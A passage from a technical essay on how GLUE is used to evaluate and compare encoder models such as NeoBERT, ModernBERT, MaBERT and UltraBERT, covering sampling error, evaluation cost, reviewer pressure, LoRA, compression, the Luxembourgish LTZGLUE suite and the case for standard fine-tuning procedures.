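A team can also use GLUE before it has a finished model to compare with anyone else's, as NeoBERT's developers did with their ten successive versions. They started from a model much like BERT-base and pretrained each version for a million steps. To save computing, they fine-tuned each one on GLUE with only six combinations of settings. These are the effects they report:

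| Change | Effect on the GLUE score | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Web text instead of books and Wikipedia | +3.6% | Yes |
| 250 million parameters instead of 120 million | +2.9% | Yes |
| Different optimiser and learning-rate schedule | −0.5% | Yes |
| 20% of words hidden instead of 15% | −0.7% | Yes |
| Tokenizer from the language model LLaMA 2 | −2.1% | No |
| Several texts packed into one sequence | −2.8% | No |

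GLUE is precise enough for some of these decisions. For a model that scores about 85, a change of 2% or more is at least 1.7 points, nearly four times the sampling error when comparing two encoders of this size. The two smallest changes are worth about half a point, which could be chance. The developers kept both anyway, hoping for a benefit in longer training, which they could not afford to test.

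Warner and colleagues used a single GLUE task in a similar way, regularly measuring accuracy on MNLI while pretraining ModernBERT. The larger model stopped improving on MNLI and two other measures for a few hundred billion tokens, so they went back to an earlier checkpoint and trained the last 800 billion tokens at a tenth of the learning rate. MNLI suits this purpose better than the full GLUE average because its development set is large, so its scores have little sampling error.

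The team did not always follow MNLI results, however. Tokenizers from the BERT and RoBERTa generation did well on MNLI, but the team rejected them because they lacked support for code and had been built from old text, weaknesses that no GLUE task would have revealed.

Kim and Park used GLUE both to choose MaBERT's design and to check the finished model. The encoder mixes ordinary Transformer layers, which compare every word with every other, with Mamba layers, which read through a text in order and need less computation on long inputs. Of the eight arrangements they compared, the two with only one type of layer scored 40 and 43 on GLUE's CoLA task, while the six mixtures scored between 51 and 57. The standard deviation between fine-tuning runs was about two points, so the advantage of mixing is clear.

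The choice among the mixtures is less so. The arrangement they selected had the best mean in six of the eight result columns, but its lead on CoLA was only 0.1 points.

For the final comparison, Kim and Park pretrained BERT, DeBERTa and three other rivals again on the same text, with the same training budget, so they didn't need published scores and could have chosen any benchmark. The main advantage they claim for MaBERT is speed. When inputs grow from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it trains 2.36 times as fast as the average of the rival encoders. GLUE serves as a check that the faster design has not lost accuracy on ordinary tasks. GLUE has no long texts, so it can't be used to test how well MaBERT understands them.

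### What a GLUE evaluation costs

Evaluating one new encoder on GLUE takes little compute compared with pretraining it. The sweep that Park and colleagues describe takes 936 fine-tuning runs, but most of them use small datasets. The runs process about 58 million examples in total, counting each example again on every pass. Each example has at most 128 tokens, so the sweep processes at most 7.5 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of the 2 trillion on which the team pretrained UltraBERT.

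The speeds that Warner and colleagues measured allow a rough estimate in hours. On one high-end consumer graphics card, BERT-base reads about 180,000 tokens a second and BERT-large about 54,000. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as reading, so:

hours ≈ 3 × 7.5 billion / (tokens per second × 3,600)

This gives about 35 hours for BERT-base and 115 for BERT-large. Most GLUE inputs are much shorter than 128 tokens, which reduces the time needed, but small batches and repeated scoring on the development sets increase it.

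Repeating the sweep for the 13 encoders whose scores Park and colleagues copied would take around 1,000 hours, or six weeks, on the same card. Pretraining ModernBERT-base took 246 hours on eight much faster processors. A laboratory that can pretrain encoders could therefore repeat the sweep for competing models, but doing so would be a serious burden for a student with one graphics card.

Evaluating older models takes more than computing time. Each has its own tokenizer, code and sensitivity to settings, and a team that handles one of them badly will understate a rival's performance. Warner and colleagues worried about this, so they reported GTE-en-MLM's published scores instead of their own measurements.

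Ready-made code and settings reduce this work for GLUE. Dehghani and colleagues note that researchers commonly copy hyperparameters and code from successful models, and that several language papers reuse BERT's settings unchanged. New encoder papers do much the same. For example, Shtopko and colleagues follow Ettin's fine-tuning procedure.

### Why one team cannot easily drop GLUE

Moving from GLUE to another benchmark is what economists call a coordination problem. A team that reports only a benchmark it considers better can't compare its model with its rivals' published GLUE scores, and may have to fine-tune every rival model itself. If all teams switched together, each could test its own model and copy the other scores, as they do now. But as long as the others stay with GLUE, each team gains by staying too, even if all of them would prefer something else.

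The evaluation of UltraBERT shows how much fine-tuning researchers avoid by using published scores. The table shows how many fine-tuning runs each benchmark requires for one encoder, calculated from the settings Park and colleagues list.

| Benchmark | Task | Runs per encoder |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE | Eight sentence tasks | 936 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Question answering | 54 |
| MultiCoNER v2 | Marking names | 54 |
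| Few-NERD | Marking names | 18 |
| RewardBench | Choosing the better chatbot answer | 18 |
| BEIR | Search | 10 |
| MLDR | Search in long documents | 1 |

GLUE needs six times as many runs as the other six benchmarks together. Its four small tasks account for 864 of the 936, because their unstable scores call for several seeds. The noise in these tasks makes a careful GLUE evaluation laborious, and that gives researchers a further reason to copy old scores. (The gap in computing time is smaller than the gap in runs, since the other benchmarks have longer inputs.)

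Park and colleagues would have avoided 3,744 fine-tuning runs on four encoders if they had left out GLUE. Testing all 17 encoders on everything else takes at most 2,635 runs, so the work of rerunning rival models did not stop them from adding newer benchmarks. They reported those alongside GLUE, which is the usual compromise. Adding a benchmark takes some extra work, but removing GLUE also means losing a comparison that readers expect.

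Their results could make the next team's choice easier. They report scores for 17 encoders on several newer classification and search tests, and are releasing their evaluation code. Another developer who follows the same procedure could now copy those scores as readily as GLUE scores.

### Pressure from reviewers

Dehghani and colleagues argue that researchers are free to choose their benchmarks only in theory. They say almost any machine learning researcher will eventually have a reviewer complain that a method was not tested on a particular dataset, or that it did not set a new record there, so researchers learn to make safe choices. Reviewers may ask for an established benchmark whether or not it suits the paper, which also makes a faulty benchmark hard to repair or retire.

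GLUE is their main example. They write that a new pretrained model has to "shine on GLUE" to improve its chances of acceptance by reviewers and the wider community. They also worry that this gives researchers an incentive to make small changes to established models, because an unfamiliar design must compete at once with models that many teams have spent years tuning for the same tasks.

The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Dehghani and colleagues do not quote any reviews. They found that every highly cited paper used GLUE, which would also be expected if authors wanted to compare their models with BERT. Because they counted only successful papers, we cannot tell from their data whether papers without GLUE were rejected more often.

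Better evidence could come from the public reviews at ICLR, the conference that accepted the Ettin paper, and TMLR, the journal that published *NeoBERT*. A researcher could count how often reviewers ask for GLUE results and check how papers without them fare. This would still miss some of the pressure to report GLUE, because authors who expect the request will include the results from the start.

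### Fine-tuning methods

Some researchers use GLUE to compare ways of fine-tuning a model rather than models themselves. The best-known method of this kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), introduced in 2021. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in a model's weight matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k. When r is much smaller than d and k, LoRA trains far fewer numbers than W contains. For a 768 × 768 matrix, the size found in BERT-base, and r = 8, it trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

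The LoRA paper reports GLUE results, as do the papers on later variants such as AdaLoRA and BiLoRA. GLUE suits comparisons of fine-tuning methods in some ways. All the methods start from the same pretrained encoder, so differences in pretraining data or architecture cannot affect the result. The tasks also range from 2,490 to nearly 400,000 training examples, so researchers can see whether a method works when data are scarce.

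Researchers in this field have an extra reason to be careful about small differences in score, because two good ways of fine-tuning the same encoder may perform almost equally.

### Compression and BabyLM

Compression researchers try to make a model smaller while keeping most of its ability. They naturally compare the smaller model with the original, and when the original is BERT, they use GLUE. For instance, DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. In the table that Shtopko and colleagues compiled, it has 61% of BERT-base's parameters and keeps 96% of its GLUE score (81.5 compared with 84.7).

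That percentage is flattering, because a GLUE score does not start from zero. A program that always gave the most common label, and scored nothing on CoLA and STS-B, would average about 40 on the usual eight tasks. Measured from there, DistilBERT keeps 93% of what BERT-base gained:

(81.5 − 40) / (84.7 − 40) = 0.93

Nearly half the gap between the two models comes from RTE, where DistilBERT scores 66.1 and BERT-base 78.2. Some of that difference could come from a different fine-tuning procedure.

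GLUE also has the most headroom for small models. In Shtopko and colleagues' comparison, the four English encoders with up to 35 million parameters score from 79.0 to 86.0, and the four multilingual models score from 77.5 to 85.1. Gaps of several points are much easier to interpret than the tenths of a point that separate larger encoders.

The BabyLM challenge is another source of weaker models. Teams pretrain a language model on at most 100 million words, roughly the amount a child might hear before adolescence. The evaluation has included fine-tuning on a selection of GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, alongside grammar tests that need no fine-tuning. The organisers choose the tests and supply the evaluation code, so entrants all take the same tests under similar conditions without having to coordinate.

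### GLUE-style suites for other languages

Researchers have copied GLUE's format for Korean, Russian, Bulgarian, Sinhala and other languages. A recent example is *LTZGLUE* (Plum, Körner and colleagues, 2026), which collects eight tasks to test encoders in Luxembourgish, a language with about 400,000 speakers. Until then, Luxembourgish had only a handful of datasets, mostly small and drawn from news. The team borrowed GLUE's idea of a common set of varied tasks. Comparability with old GLUE scores was not a reason, since scores on Luxembourgish tasks cannot be compared with scores on English ones.

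| Task | How the team made it |
|---|---|
| Headline acceptability | Gave half the news articles a headline from a similar article |
| Linguistic acceptability, two labels | Damaged correct dictionary sentences |
| Linguistic acceptability, five labels | Used the same sentences and asked for the type of error |
| Sentiment | Had two native speakers label sentences from opinion pieces |
| Named entities | Merged two existing datasets |
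| Topic | Used the news site's own categories |
| Intent | Translated commands for a voice assistant |
| Textual entailment | Corrected a machine translation of RTE |

The suite improves on GLUE in some respects. No GLUE task requires a model to label individual words, as the suite's named-entity task does. The headline task avoids the main artefact in MNLI. Every headline is genuine, whether or not it belongs to the article, so a model should learn little from the headline alone. To make word overlap less useful, Plum and colleagues looked for wrong headlines on the same subject, from articles published at least 30 days before or after the original.

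Other weaknesses of GLUE recur in the intent and sentiment tasks. The intent task has only 66 test examples, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3.7 points, nearly twice that of ModernBERT-base's accuracy on RTE. The two people who labelled sentiment agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.45 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). About 73% of the sentiment test sentences are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would be about 73% accurate.

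Converting a task can easily damage its labels, as happened with the entailment task. Plum and colleagues had ChatGPT-5.1 improve the Luxembourgish sentences and a smaller model rate the results, and they discarded nearly a quarter of the data as poor. A further check flagged almost 10% of the labels as wrong. ChatGPT-5.1 had often "corrected" deliberate contradictions and factual errors, so the sentences no longer matched their labels. The team then repaired those sentences by hand.

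### Why newer benchmarks have not replaced GLUE

Dehghani and colleagues write that once models match people on a benchmark, most researchers typically lose interest in it, and someone may release a harder version. A harder version of GLUE came out in 2019, but encoder developers kept using the original.

SuperGLUE was a poor replacement for GLUE in encoder papers, partly because its development-set scores are even less precise. Three of its eight development sets are very small, with 57 examples for CB, 100 for COPA and 104 for WSC. If a model scored 90% on every task, its average would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, compared with 0.45 for ModernBERT-base on GLUE. Several tasks also need more than a simple classifier on top of the encoder, such as ReCoRD, in which the model fills in missing names. SuperGLUE didn't stay unsolved for long either, as the largest models had outscored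 people on it by early 2021.

HANS and AdvGLUE, which are harder variants of GLUE's own tasks, are good for finding weaknesses in a model. HANS tests for one family of shortcuts, and AdvGLUE uses examples selected because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa. But neither gives a fair estimate of how a model will perform on ordinary text, which is what a developer choosing an encoder usually wants to know.

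MTEB is now standard alongside GLUE, but it measures how useful an encoder's vectors are, and pretraining alone does not prepare an encoder to produce useful vectors. *NeoBERT* reports that when models were tested on MTEB without further training, BERT-base beat both BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, and it calls such results inconclusive. After further training, a score reflects the quality of that training as well as the encoder, and *NeoBERT* notes that the methods behind the top MTEB scores are costly and hard to reproduce.

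MTEB scores from different papers can also be harder to compare than GLUE scores because the papers may use different versions of the benchmark and different training data. NeoBERT averages 51.3 on the original English version after training on a collection of about nine million documents. EdgeCoder, with about a seventh as many parameters, averages 51.1, but on the second English version and after training on a million search examples. The two scores therefore do not show that the models are equally good. Updating a benchmark can fix its faults, but it also makes new scores harder to compare with earlier ones. GLUE's datasets have hardly changed since 2018, so new scores are easier to compare with old ones, though the faults remain.

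Most new language benchmarks are made for models that generate text. Warner and colleagues found few standard tests of long inputs that suited encoders, because the best-known ones require a written answer. Park and colleagues avoided this problem on their multiple-choice tests by having the encoder fill in a hidden answer letter, but they left those tests out of the main comparison of encoders. The best candidates to replace GLUE for classification are probably tests such as RewardBench and Few-NERD, for which Park and colleagues have now reported a full set of scores.

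### The call for standard fine-tuning procedures

*NeoBERT* ends by asking researchers to develop standard fine-tuning procedures for encoders. The model's developers did this for MTEB by giving every model the same further training. But for GLUE, they ran a hyperparameter sweep for NeoBERT and copied existing scores for the other models.

NeoBERT's GLUE sweep shows why a standard would help. Its developers started four tasks from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI, whereas ModernBERT's developers did so for only three, with QNLI being the difference. NeoBERT's developers averaged the two metrics where a task has two, but many of the scores beside NeoBERT's use only one. The text of their appendix lists 40 combinations of settings, but a table caption lists 60, and some of the chosen settings appear only in the longer list. A reader trying to repeat the evaluation would have to guess which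 list is right.

A common procedure is feasible, since Ettin, EdgeCoder and UltraBERT already use versions of the same one. Park and colleagues closely reproduced two Ettin scores, which suggests that it works. A full standard would also fix the metrics, the starting point for each task, the number of combinations and the number of seeds, and include shared code. Someone would then have to run BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTaV3 and the other common baselines through it once. By the estimate above, that would take a few weeks on one graphics card or a few days on a small cluster.

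Training every model the same way can still be unfair to some. A fixed number of training steps favours encoders that adapt quickly, and a fixed range of learning rates favours those whose best value lies inside it. Giving every model a hyperparameter sweep of the same size reduces this problem but takes more compute. A standard procedure would make GLUE scores easier to compare, but RTE would still have 277 development pairs, and GLUE would still contain no search tasks or long documents. A standard procedure might do more good on a newer benchmark that has not yet accumulated scores produced in different ways.

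NeoBERT also calls for tests that need no fine-tuning, which would remove differences in fine-tuning procedure. But an encoder's score on such tests may depend on whether its pretraining text included instructions. Park and colleagues found that UltraBERT could answer multiple-choice questions without fine-tuning, and they credit the instruction data that made up 2.5% of its pretraining text. An encoder pretrained without instructions, as BERT was, might therefore fail because the question format was unfamiliar, even if it would make a good classifier after an hour of fine-tuning.
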